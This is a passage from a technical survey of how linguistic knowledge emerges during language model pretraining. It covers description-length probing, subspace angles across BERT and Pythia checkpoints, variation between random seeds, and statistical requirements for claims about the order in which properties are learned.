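Pimentel and colleagues accepted that pretraining may make syntax easier to extract, but objected that nobody had defined ease rigorously. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring it in bits. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a model's representations of a text, but only the sender has the labels, such as part-of-speech tags. The description length, or codelength, is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. It is short if nouns and verbs lie in clearly separate regions, and long if the representations have no structure that matches the labels, because the sender then has to spell out almost every tag.

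Description-length probing is based on the minimum description length principle from statistics, which favours the class of models that allows the shortest encoding of the data (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Researchers have applied it to checkpoints of BERT and Pythia, partly because codelength can keep falling after a probe's accuracy has stopped rising.

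### The cost of a label

A sender without a probe can treat all $K$ labels as equally likely and encode each label in $\log_2 K$ bits. This uniform code takes about 4,087 bits for 1,000 tokens and 17 part-of-speech tags.

A probe shortens the message because it gives every possible label a probability, and a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. A correct tag takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. Ordinary probes minimise the sum of these code lengths during training.

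The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. If a huge probe had memorised all 1,000 tags, the labels would take almost no bits to send, but only because the probe's parameters contained them. Voita and Titov therefore also count the bits needed to describe the probe, using either an online or a variational code.

### The online code

In the online code, the sender never transmits the probe. Sender and receiver agree in advance on its architecture, its initial parameters and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code. Both sides then train a probe on that block and, since they start from the same parameters and data, end up with identical probes. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block, both sides train a new probe on the first two blocks, and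 so on to the end:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Imagine two checkpoints of one model. A part-of-speech probe trained on all 1,000 tokens reaches the same accuracy on both, but the bits might add up like this:

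| Tokens in the block | Examples the probe has learned from | Bits, checkpoint A | Bits, checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 409 | 409 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 290 | 110 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 280 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 221 | 181 |
| Total | | 1,200 | 800 |

By the last block, the probes perform almost equally well, at 0.37 and 0.30 bits per tag. After 100 examples, however, the probe on checkpoint A still needs 2.9 bits per tag, while the one on checkpoint B needs only 1.1. The accuracy of the fully trained probes does not show this early difference.

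Because codelength grows with the number of tokens and labels, Voita and Titov also report compression:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

Checkpoint A has a compression of 4,087 / 1,200 = 3.4, and checkpoint B has a compression of 5.1. A compression of 1 means the representations did not help.

Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total number of examples, so each measurement requires ten probes. The ten training sets together contain about as many examples as the full dataset, so training the probes takes less computation than their number suggests.

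### The variational code

The variational code includes the probe in the message. Instead of a fixed number, each weight of the probe has a range of plausible values, described by a distribution $\beta$ that training adjusts. Sender and receiver agree on a starting distribution $\gamma$ beforehand. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

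The first term is the description length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\gamma$. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions has a short description, because the sender only has to specify it roughly. The second term is the description length of the labels.

Voita and Titov chose a $\gamma$ that favours weights near zero, so training also removes units that the probe does not need. On the first LSTM layer of ELMo, their probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training reduced these layers to 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, and to 272 and 260 units for the random tags of a control task.

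The two codes gave similar results on that ELMo layer, 85 kilobits for the variational code and 96 for the online code. However, Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes were much longer than online codes for images, so a variational score from one study may not be comparable with an online score from another.

### Trained and untrained models

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. This untrained baseline is much like Hewitt and Liang's. The table gives first-layer results, computed with the online code. The dependency probe takes two words and predicts the relation between them.

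| Task | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Kilobits, untrained | Kilobits, trained | Compression, untrained | Compression, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 95.7% | 97.8% | 294 | 192 | 38.5 | 58.8 |
| Dependency relations | 90.3% | 94.0% | 106 | 74 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Constituents | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,081 | 570 | 8.2 | 15.6 |

For part-of-speech tagging, training raises probe accuracy by two points and shortens the description length by a third. Compression can therefore rise more over training than accuracy can.

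Codelength also depended less on the probe's settings and random seed than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of ten probe settings, whereas the real tags ranked first by codelength in all ten. The order of ELMo's two LSTM layers changed with the probe's random seed when measured by accuracy, but not when measured by codelength. This stability helps checkpoint studies because small fluctuations in the scores can move the apparent start of a plateau.

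### Nine tasks over two million steps of BERT

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, applied the variational code to the five MultiBERTs runs that have checkpoints. In pilot experiments, many tasks had almost reached their final scores by step 20,000, where the official checkpoints begin, so they loaded the five models from step 0 and repeated the first 40,000 steps. For the curves they used 29 new checkpoints per seed: step 10, every 100 steps up to 1,000, and every 1,000 steps up to 19,000. The official corpus is not public, so they built a similar one from public copies of Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The new scores closely matched the official ones where the two series overlapped.

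This gave 290 checkpoints and, with nine tasks, 2,610 probes. Each probe is linear and takes a weighted mix of BERT's layers as input. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the per-label scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. They give codelength as a percentage of its value at step 0, so 40% means 2.5 times the compression of the untrained model.

| Task | What the probe decides for each token | How F1 develops |
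|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | its tag | 90% of final score by about step 10,000 |
| Topic | which of 20 newsgroups the text comes from | 90% of final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | its meaning-based category | similar, but varies more |
| Dependencies | its relation to its head | steepest before step 10,000, then slow growth until about 100,000 |
| Coreference | whether it belongs to an expression that refers to the same thing as another | same as dependencies |
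| Named entities | whether it is part of a name, and of what type | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | whether the film review is positive | early growth, small further gain after step 100,000 |
| Inference | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | same as sentiment |
| Question answering | whether it belongs to the answer | mostly near the 50% baseline, some gain after step 100,000 |

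Some of these tasks are simpler than their names suggest. The dependency probe must predict the relation without information about which word is the head, and it does not have to build a tree.

Most of the gain comes between steps 1,000 and 10,000 (0.05% to 0.5% of training). Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise this as rapid acquisition of syntax after 0.5% of training, but on their curves that point is closer to the end of the steep phase than to its start. The timing also depends on the task, with parts of speech reaching 90% of their final score at 0.5% of training and dependencies at about 5%. Part-of-speech F1 already exceeds 60% at step 0, which makes the 90% mark easier to reach.

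By their count, 10,000 steps cover about 133 million tokens. They point out that at least 60 languages have this much text in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, so pretraining a model for such a language could be worthwhile. The count relies on their reconstructed corpus, in which a sentence pair averages only about 52 tokens. If the official runs used longer sequences, those models had processed more text by the same step.

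Fine-tuning the whole model from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million gave similar results. Most tasks had their largest improvement between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Part-of-speech tagging was an exception because even the untrained model could reach the final score after fine-tuning. Dependency labelling improved substantially up to the last checkpoint.

### Where the later gains come from

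The slow growth after step 10,000 is uneven across labels. Among parts of speech, nouns keep improving while the other classes stay flat. Among named-entity labels, the scores for people, organisations, products and events rise late, while those for times and numbers level off early. English has a small, nearly fixed set of determiners and pronouns, but new nouns and names keep appearing in the corpus. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that most of the later improvement comes from such open-ended knowledge.

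Dependencies also show a late gain that looks more syntactic. Relations involving function words converge early, while relations between clauses converge only towards step 100,000, and modifiers improve more from then on. This coincides with gains in sentiment and inference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model is learning to connect words over longer distances, but did not test this directly. If they are right, the 0.5% figure applies to the easier part of syntax.

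For parts of speech, codelength keeps falling after F1 has converged. For coreference, question answering and inference, F1 hardly improves, but codelength falls throughout pretraining. The model seems to arrange the relevant information more consistently even though the linear probe makes about as many mistakes as before.

The layers the probe relies on also change during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues track them with a centre of gravity, $\sum_i \alpha_i\, i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight the probe gives to layer $i$. Between steps 100 and 1,000 it falls into the lower half of the network for all nine tasks, then rises until about step 10,000. From then until step 500,000, the tasks' centres of gravity diverge. Topic moves to lower layers, syntax and simpler semantic tasks settle in the middle, and sentiment and inference move to higher layers. The finding that BERT's layers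 follow a sequence from simple to complex linguistic tasks therefore applies to a late stage of training.

### Angles between subspaces

The weights of a linear probe form a matrix with one column for each label. The columns define a subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional space, namely the directions from which the probe reads the property. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measure how far two such subspaces point in different directions. For probes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they find perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, collect them in matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and compute

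$$\text{angles} = \arccos(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{singular values of } Q_A^{T} Q_B$$

The angles between identical subspaces are all 0°. A floor and a wall share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their angles are 0° and 90°. In 768 dimensions, the angles between two random subspaces of 36 dimensions each, one dimension per dependency label, average about 80°. Unlike SVCCA, this comparison does not require running the same words through both models, so researchers can compare a part-of-speech probe with an inference probe trained on different texts.

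Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspace for a task turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, it turned by 5° to 20°. The slowdown per step was much greater than the difference in angles, because the early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the late ones 100,000. Some of the remaining change may be noise from fitting a new probe each time. Fitting several probes to the same checkpoint would show how much.

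Related tasks have overlapping subspaces. The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies are close together, and the one for coreference is close to both early in training. The subspace for names overlaps with those for parts of speech and semantic tags but less with the one for dependencies, and the topic subspace is separate from the rest. This pattern is already present at step 0, before training, probably because the untrained vectors identify words, and words that share a tag often share a dependency relation too. The overlap increases between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and then decreases. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe it as greatest during the critical phase of learning, but it peaks after the steep rise in F1.

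*Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) derives subspaces for the grammatical contrasts in BLiMP at nine checkpoints and does not find a late separation. The subspaces grow throughout training, and their overlap generally increases. Contrasts within the same phenomenon overlap more than others. The two results may be compatible, because grammatical contrasts could come to share more structure while grammar as a whole separates from topic and sentiment, but the methods differ too much to settle this.

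Angles between subspaces are harder to interpret across seeds. Nothing aligns the axes of two separately trained networks, so the same arrangement of nouns and verbs could have a different orientation in each. At the same step, subspaces from different seeds are more than 80° apart, about as far as unrelated ones.

### The same measures on Pythia

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could not extend their study to autoregressive models because the probe scores had already converged at the earliest available checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues later extended it to Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, which have checkpoints from step 1. They used the same type of probe on seven of the nine tasks, leaving out question answering and inference.

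In Pythia, F1 and codelength both begin to improve around step 1,000. F1 rises quickly until about step 10,000, when codelength also stabilizes, so codelength adds less information about timing than it did for parts of speech in BERT. It does separate the models by size on semantic tasks, where models above 100 million parameters end at a percentage of their untrained codelength 5 to 10 points lower than smaller models do. On syntactic tasks, all sizes end at a similar percentage.

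Van der Wal and colleagues note that the phases occur at the same time as in BERT, which is true if time is measured in training steps but not in tokens. Ten thousand Pythia steps cover 21 billion tokens, more than 150 times the 133 million that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimate for BERT. The match in steps fits the idea that the number of updates limits how early syntax scores can rise more than the amount of text does. It may also partly reflect similar learning-rate schedules, since both begin with a warm-up.

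The angle between successive checkpoints rises until step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000 and then falls to around 20°. It roughly follows Pythia's learning rate, so the subspaces could appear to settle because the updates get smaller or because the model has finished learning something.

The curves for different model sizes are almost interchangeable, with average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for codelength and 0.94 for angles. Researchers who lack the compute to probe a large model at every step could probably estimate its learning schedule from a small one. The correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, though, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly.

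### Grammar and humour, layer by layer

Gjinika and colleagues used the online code on Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Three of their five tasks each cover one type of error from BLiMP, the fourth mixes four types of agreement error, and the fifth is about humour. The probe classifies each sentence into one of two classes from the average of its token vectors. In the table, compression is highest on the last layer of the smallest model.

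| Task | Positive example | Negative example | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Chad slows the cart. | Chad disappears the cart. | 2.9 |
| Coordinate structures | What paintings has Melissa looked like and Erin revealed? | the same question with "paintings" placed after "like" | 4.8 |
| Passive | Deborah isn't disturbed by this hospital. | Deborah isn't laughed by this hospital. | 4.4 |
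| Mix | That teacher tours the hills. | That teacher tour the hills. | 1.5 |
| Humour | Is it OK to use my AM radio after noon? | a headline-like sentence about possible British sanctions against the Maldives | 7.5 |

Compression changes little after the first 41 billion tokens, or about step 20,000. Accuracy can hide large differences in compression. For coordinate structures in the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at the final checkpoint averages 97.55% across layers with a standard deviation of 0.02, while compression ranges from 2.1 to 10. The worst layer therefore needs almost five times as many bits as the best. At step 512, the probe on the last layer already has 95.25% accuracy but a compression of only 3.77.

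The middle layers generally compress best. In the 160-million-parameter model, upper layers reach compression of 7 to 9 on coordinate structures and passives, against mostly 3 to 4 for the lowest third. Humour compresses well everywhere, probably because its negative examples include newspaper headlines, which a probe can recognise by their style without detecting humour.

Late in training, from about 150 to 180 billion tokens, the last layer's compression scores fall on every task but Mix in the two smaller models, while they stay mostly stable in the 410-million-parameter model. Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting words and loses other linguistic information, but that would not explain why the largest model differs. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a late drop in the performance of small models, known as saturation, which earlier work attributes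 to a mismatch between the size of the representations and the demands of the output layer. This explanation fits the pattern across sizes better.

The Mix curve is almost flat and never reaches 2, even in the largest model. Gjinika and colleagues infer that the models have limited ability to recognise errors in general, but the probe may be the problem. Averaging the vectors dilutes an error that affects a single word, and the probe has only 4,000 sentences to learn four kinds of error from.

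The models' own predictions support this reading. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared the probabilities that Pythia gives to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The preference for correct forms levels off between 1 and 10 billion training tokens, when the correct form is roughly 30 to 35 times as probable. Their tests differ from the Mix sentences, but a model with preferences this strong is unlikely to lack all information about inflection.

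### Late changes by other measures

In recent work on Pythia that did not use codelength, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the embeddings of their test words approach their final state only after 100 billion tokens, long after the models' preference for correct forms has settled. They conclude that models master word forms before meaning. Their evidence that meaning comes later is indirect, because a vector can rotate or grow without any change in what it encodes.

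*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports a similar gap. Correlations between Pythia's embeddings and linguistic features peak at about 15% of training, but the embeddings keep changing substantially after that. The words that move closest together after step 20,000 are inflected forms of rare nouns. BERT's late gains on nouns and names follow the same pattern, with categories settling early and rare words joining them later.

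*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for each word's inflection and its lemma, or dictionary form. Inflection accuracy stayed high throughout training, while lemma accuracy fell. Selectivity, the margin over a control task, increased. As with ELMo, part of that increase may only reflect words becoming harder to identify, as the falling lemma accuracy also suggests.

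### Limits of codelength

A code can be shorter because the probe needs fewer examples, makes better final predictions, or assigns more suitable probabilities without getting any more labels right. The last is possible because a confident mistake adds many more bits to the code than a hesitant one. Such differences matter most for large probes on small datasets. With 4,000 sentences, the first block of the online code contains about four, and a probe with two hidden layers can easily learn the wrong rule from them.

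Codelength also depends on how much annotated text the researcher uses. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that it grows without limit as the dataset grows, unless the representations determine the labels completely. Dividing by the uniform code, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does to compare languages with different inventories of sounds, only partly solves this. Suppose that the probe for one checkpoint spends 500 bits on learning and then 0.2 bits per tag, and the probe for a second checkpoint spends 1,500 bits on learning and then 0.1 bits per tag. With 17 tags, the compressions are:

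| Tokens | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 19.9 | 35.5 |

Both scores rise with the size of the dataset, and the order of the two checkpoints reverses. This may partly explain why Gjinika and colleagues found lower compression for causatives, for which they had 2,000 sentences instead of 4,000. A compression curve is therefore meaningful only if every checkpoint gets the same data, and even then its shape could change with the amount of data.

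The 2020 study proposes counting only the surplus, meaning the bits spent beyond what the best possible predictor would need:

$$\text{surplus} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n L^{*}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on label $i$ for a probe trained on the earlier examples, and $L^{*}$ is the lowest achievable loss per label. This quantity stays bounded, but as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes, it requires effectively unlimited data and a value for $L^{*}$ that researchers often cannot compute. That paper replaces $L^{*}$ with the trained predictor's test loss. Plotting this excess and the test loss as separate curves across checkpoints would show whether a probe learns faster from a later checkpoint or only predicts better with it.

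Like accuracy, codelength cannot show whether the model uses a property. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore describe their study as correlational and recommend targeted interventions for anyone studying a particular task. A loss of compression is also hard to interpret. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, compression on passives drops in the last layer after about 167 billion tokens but holds steady in the middle and upper layers, so the drop alone is not evidence that the model has become worse at passives.

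## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Performance on the inference task MNLI fell towards the end of RoBERTa's pretraining and kept rising in ALBERT's, but each curve came from a single run. Another seed might have produced a different curve with the same architecture, corpus and settings, so one run cannot show whether a trend is typical of the training process or specific to one initialisation. Probing more checkpoints from that run does not help, because they all share the same initialisation.

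Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, data, initialisation scheme and loss function. A claim such as "BERT learns parts of speech before coreference" is about the procedure, so supporting it requires repeated training runs.

Runs trained with different seeds can differ in their final probing scores, in the step at which a score starts to rise (its onset), and in where the model holds the information, such as a particular subspace or attention head. These can vary independently. For example, two runs could both end at 95% on parts of speech even if one got there 3,000 steps later, and the probes might read the tags from unrelated subspaces.

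### Similar test scores, different grammar

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI from the same pretrained parameters, varying only the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of examples that require attention to sentence structure. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on non-implications like this one, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Guessing would give 50%. Results were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories in HANS.

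McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well. Later work, summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. Models that only compared words and models that could handle sentences where comparing words is not enough fall into two separate regions of parameter space, with higher loss in between.

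This experiment used the same pretrained BERT throughout, so it could not measure the effect of the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues measured it with the 25 MultiBERTs runs. They fine-tuned each run five times and counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptable English or not) | 91.5% | 89.7% |
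| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, examples where shared words mislead | 88.3% | 81.9% |

On the misleading HANS examples, accuracy varied by nearly 20% across pretraining seeds. The pretraining seed therefore matters most on tests that depend on syntax and differ from the training data.

Seeds still affect results in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial sequences improves grammar in 3-billion-parameter models. Across three seeds, the effect on BLiMP ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the baseline varied by 1.6 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations and found that most results were stable. The few phenomena on which seeds disagreed more also tended to have low accuracy, so a single run is probably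 least reliable for constructions that a model learns poorly.

### How much the timing varies

The PolyPythias are better suited than the MultiBERTs to studying when syntactic information emerges, because they provide ten runs at each model size, with checkpoints from the first steps onwards. A new seed changes the initial parameters. It also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the training code shuffles the documents before packing them. Comparing the runs therefore cannot separate the effect of initialisation from that of data order.

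Average probe scores in these models rise mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. To compare the timing of individual runs, van der Wal and colleagues used a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). At each checkpoint they computed statistics of the parameters, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which training moves through a few unobserved states, and used it to infer each checkpoint's state from the statistics. The table gives the steps at which runs moved from one state to the next, with the spread across seeds.

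| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
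| 410 million, without two outlier runs | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

These states describe the parameters, not syntax, but they show how much the timing of an event can vary between runs. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the timing of the first change varies by less than 1,000 steps. At 410 million, it varies by more than the average step at which the change occurs, even without the outliers. The zero variation for the 160-million-parameter model partly reflects the checkpoint schedule, since a change at any point between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would appear at step 2,000.

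The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were the only runs of the 50 with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the only ones with sudden spikes in the training loss. Their parameters had left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues hoped to detect such runs early, but reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A study of a single run at this size would have had a one-in-five chance of using an unstable one.

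Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures when induction heads appear. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. In each of six training set-ups, they appeared at nearly the same point in training across three seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which uses ten seeds at each Pythia size, reports that some capabilities appear abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns they need. Consistent timing across seeds for one ability is therefore weak evidence of consistent timing for another.

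### Different subspaces behind similar curves

The description-length scores of the five MultiBERTs runs differ little between seeds, but the subspaces in which probes find the same property are more than 80° apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared their own early runs with the official ones, which had the same initial parameters but slightly different training text, and found subspaces only about 60° apart. Initialisation seems to affect where a model encodes the information more than small changes in the data do. It makes sense to average probe scores over seeds, but averaging the probes' weights would mix directions that have no common meaning.

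### Runs that grow apart while they improve

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of different runs directly. They took five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and recorded the probabilities that each run gave to every possible next token $s$ in 4,662 contexts. For two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a context $c$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

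$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}$$

which is zero when the runs give identical predictions. They then averaged it over contexts and pairs of runs.

| Steps | Difference between runs | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | all tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | tokens likely in proportion to their overall frequency |
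| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | context starts to matter |
| 2,000 onwards | falls slowly, faster in larger models | context matters increasingly |

The smallest models end about as far apart as they began, although their loss falls throughout training. Runs can improve and diverge at the same time. Suppose the next word after some phrase is "is" 75% of the time and "are" 25% of the time. Two untrained runs that both predict 50% for each word are 0 bits apart, and each is 0.19 bits from the truth. Later, one run predicts "is" with 90% probability and the other with 60%. They are now 0.13 and 0.07 bits from the truth, but 0.33 bits from each other.

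Fehlauer and colleagues find broadly the same phases on BLiMP when they restrict the comparison to the two sentences of each minimal pair. Probe scores in Pythia begin to rise around step 1,000, in the middle of the phase when runs are diverging, so one seed is a poor basis for conclusions about the steep part of a syntax curve. The learning rate is also still warming up during these steps, which Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge could affect the pattern.

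Runs with different seeds agree more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs differ more at the end of training than at the start. This matches BERT's probe scores, which improve late in training on nouns and names.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the peak arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. High agreement early in training is therefore not evidence that the runs have learned the same thing.

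### How averaging hides sharp rises

Researchers usually plot the mean over seeds, often with a shaded band for the standard deviation. Averaging can change the shape of the curve. If the score on a syntactic test jumps from 50% to 90% between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in each of five runs, but at a different time in each run, the mean rises in five separate jumps of 8 points.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Median |
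|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 82 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The mean score rises by 8 points per checkpoint, which looks like gradual learning, but no run scored the intermediate means of 58%, 66%, 74% or 82%. The mean reaches 97% of its maximum (87.3%) only at step 6,000, the onset of the slowest run. At step 4,000 the standard deviation is about 20 points, which a reader might mistake for noise in the scores, but the runs differ only in when they jump. The median preserves the jump and places it at the onset of the middle run.

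A researcher can avoid the problem by finding the onset in each run separately and reporting the spread of onsets, or by aligning the curves at their onsets before averaging them. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025), a study of image classifiers, plots every seed individually because the average exaggerated the variability of each run.

A smooth mean is sometimes the more informative summary. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of different sizes on an addition task, which each run tended to either solve or fail. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the mean rose gradually because a growing share of runs succeeded. The mean therefore tracks the chance of success across model sizes, but a mean over training steps may not match the history of any single model.

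Averaging over seeds probably distorted the published probe curves for BERT very little, since the seeds gave similar scores throughout training. But averaging over constructions can make learning look gradual even within a single run, if the model learns each construction abruptly at a different time.

### Seeds and checkpoints needed to establish an order

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model learns property A before property B. If both orders were equally likely in each run, five runs would all show the same order 6.3% of the time. This calculation gives a rough minimum for the number of seeds.

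| Runs | Runs that show the same order | Probability if the order were random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 5 | 6.3% |
| 6 | all 6 | 3.1% |
| 10 | at least 9 | 2.1% |
| 11 | all 11 | 0.1% |

A two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs at least six runs that all agree on which of two tasks has the earlier onset, and only five MultiBERTs runs have checkpoints. With the ten Pythia runs, the result is still significant if one run disagrees. Ordering nine tasks involves 36 pairs, so a cautious researcher would divide the 5% by 36, which gives about 0.14%. Reaching that level takes eleven unanimous runs, one more than Pythia has. A large, consistent gap between two onsets can justify a claim with fewer runs, because the size of the gap is evidence as well as its direction.

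More seeds cannot fully make up for checkpoints that are too far apart. If two onsets are $g$ steps apart and checkpoints come every $\Delta$ steps, with $g < \Delta$, both onsets fall between the same two checkpoints in a share $1 - g/\Delta$ of runs, and those runs don't show which came first. With onsets 500 steps apart and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, this happens in half the runs. Checkpoints should therefore be no further apart than the smallest gap of interest, and preferably half that distance or less.

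Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that all ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned subject-verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. Pythia has only one checkpoint between those steps. To tell whether the models learned agreement before or after other abilities from that period, someone would have to retrain them and save checkpoints perhaps every 100 steps for the first few thousand steps.

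The test sentences and the probe also add uncertainty. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for seeds and test examples together. It samples both the runs and the test examples with replacement, then recomputes the average difference between the two methods being compared. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the difference changes sign. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference was no longer convincing.

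When several fine-tuned models come from one pretraining run, Sellam and colleagues average their results first. The same should apply to probes, since ten probes fitted to one run still give evidence about only one run.

They also used the procedure to compare BERT after 1 million and 2 million steps, with five seeds. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). The gain on RTE, another inference task, was larger, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but not significant (p = 0.14). BERT's late improvement on MNLI therefore seems to come from the training procedure rather than from a particular run. It would take more RoBERTa runs to determine whether the same is true of RoBERTa's late decline.

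## Grammaticality tests at successive checkpoints

A probe score depends on annotated text and a trained classifier, whereas a test on minimal pairs uses only the probabilities that the model assigns. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, all generated from templates. Each set, called a paradigm, isolates one contrast. Testing a checkpoint takes a single run over the pairs.

### How models score a minimal pair

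For an autoregressive model, the probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, each given the words before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The model passes a pair if this sum is higher for the grammatical sentence.

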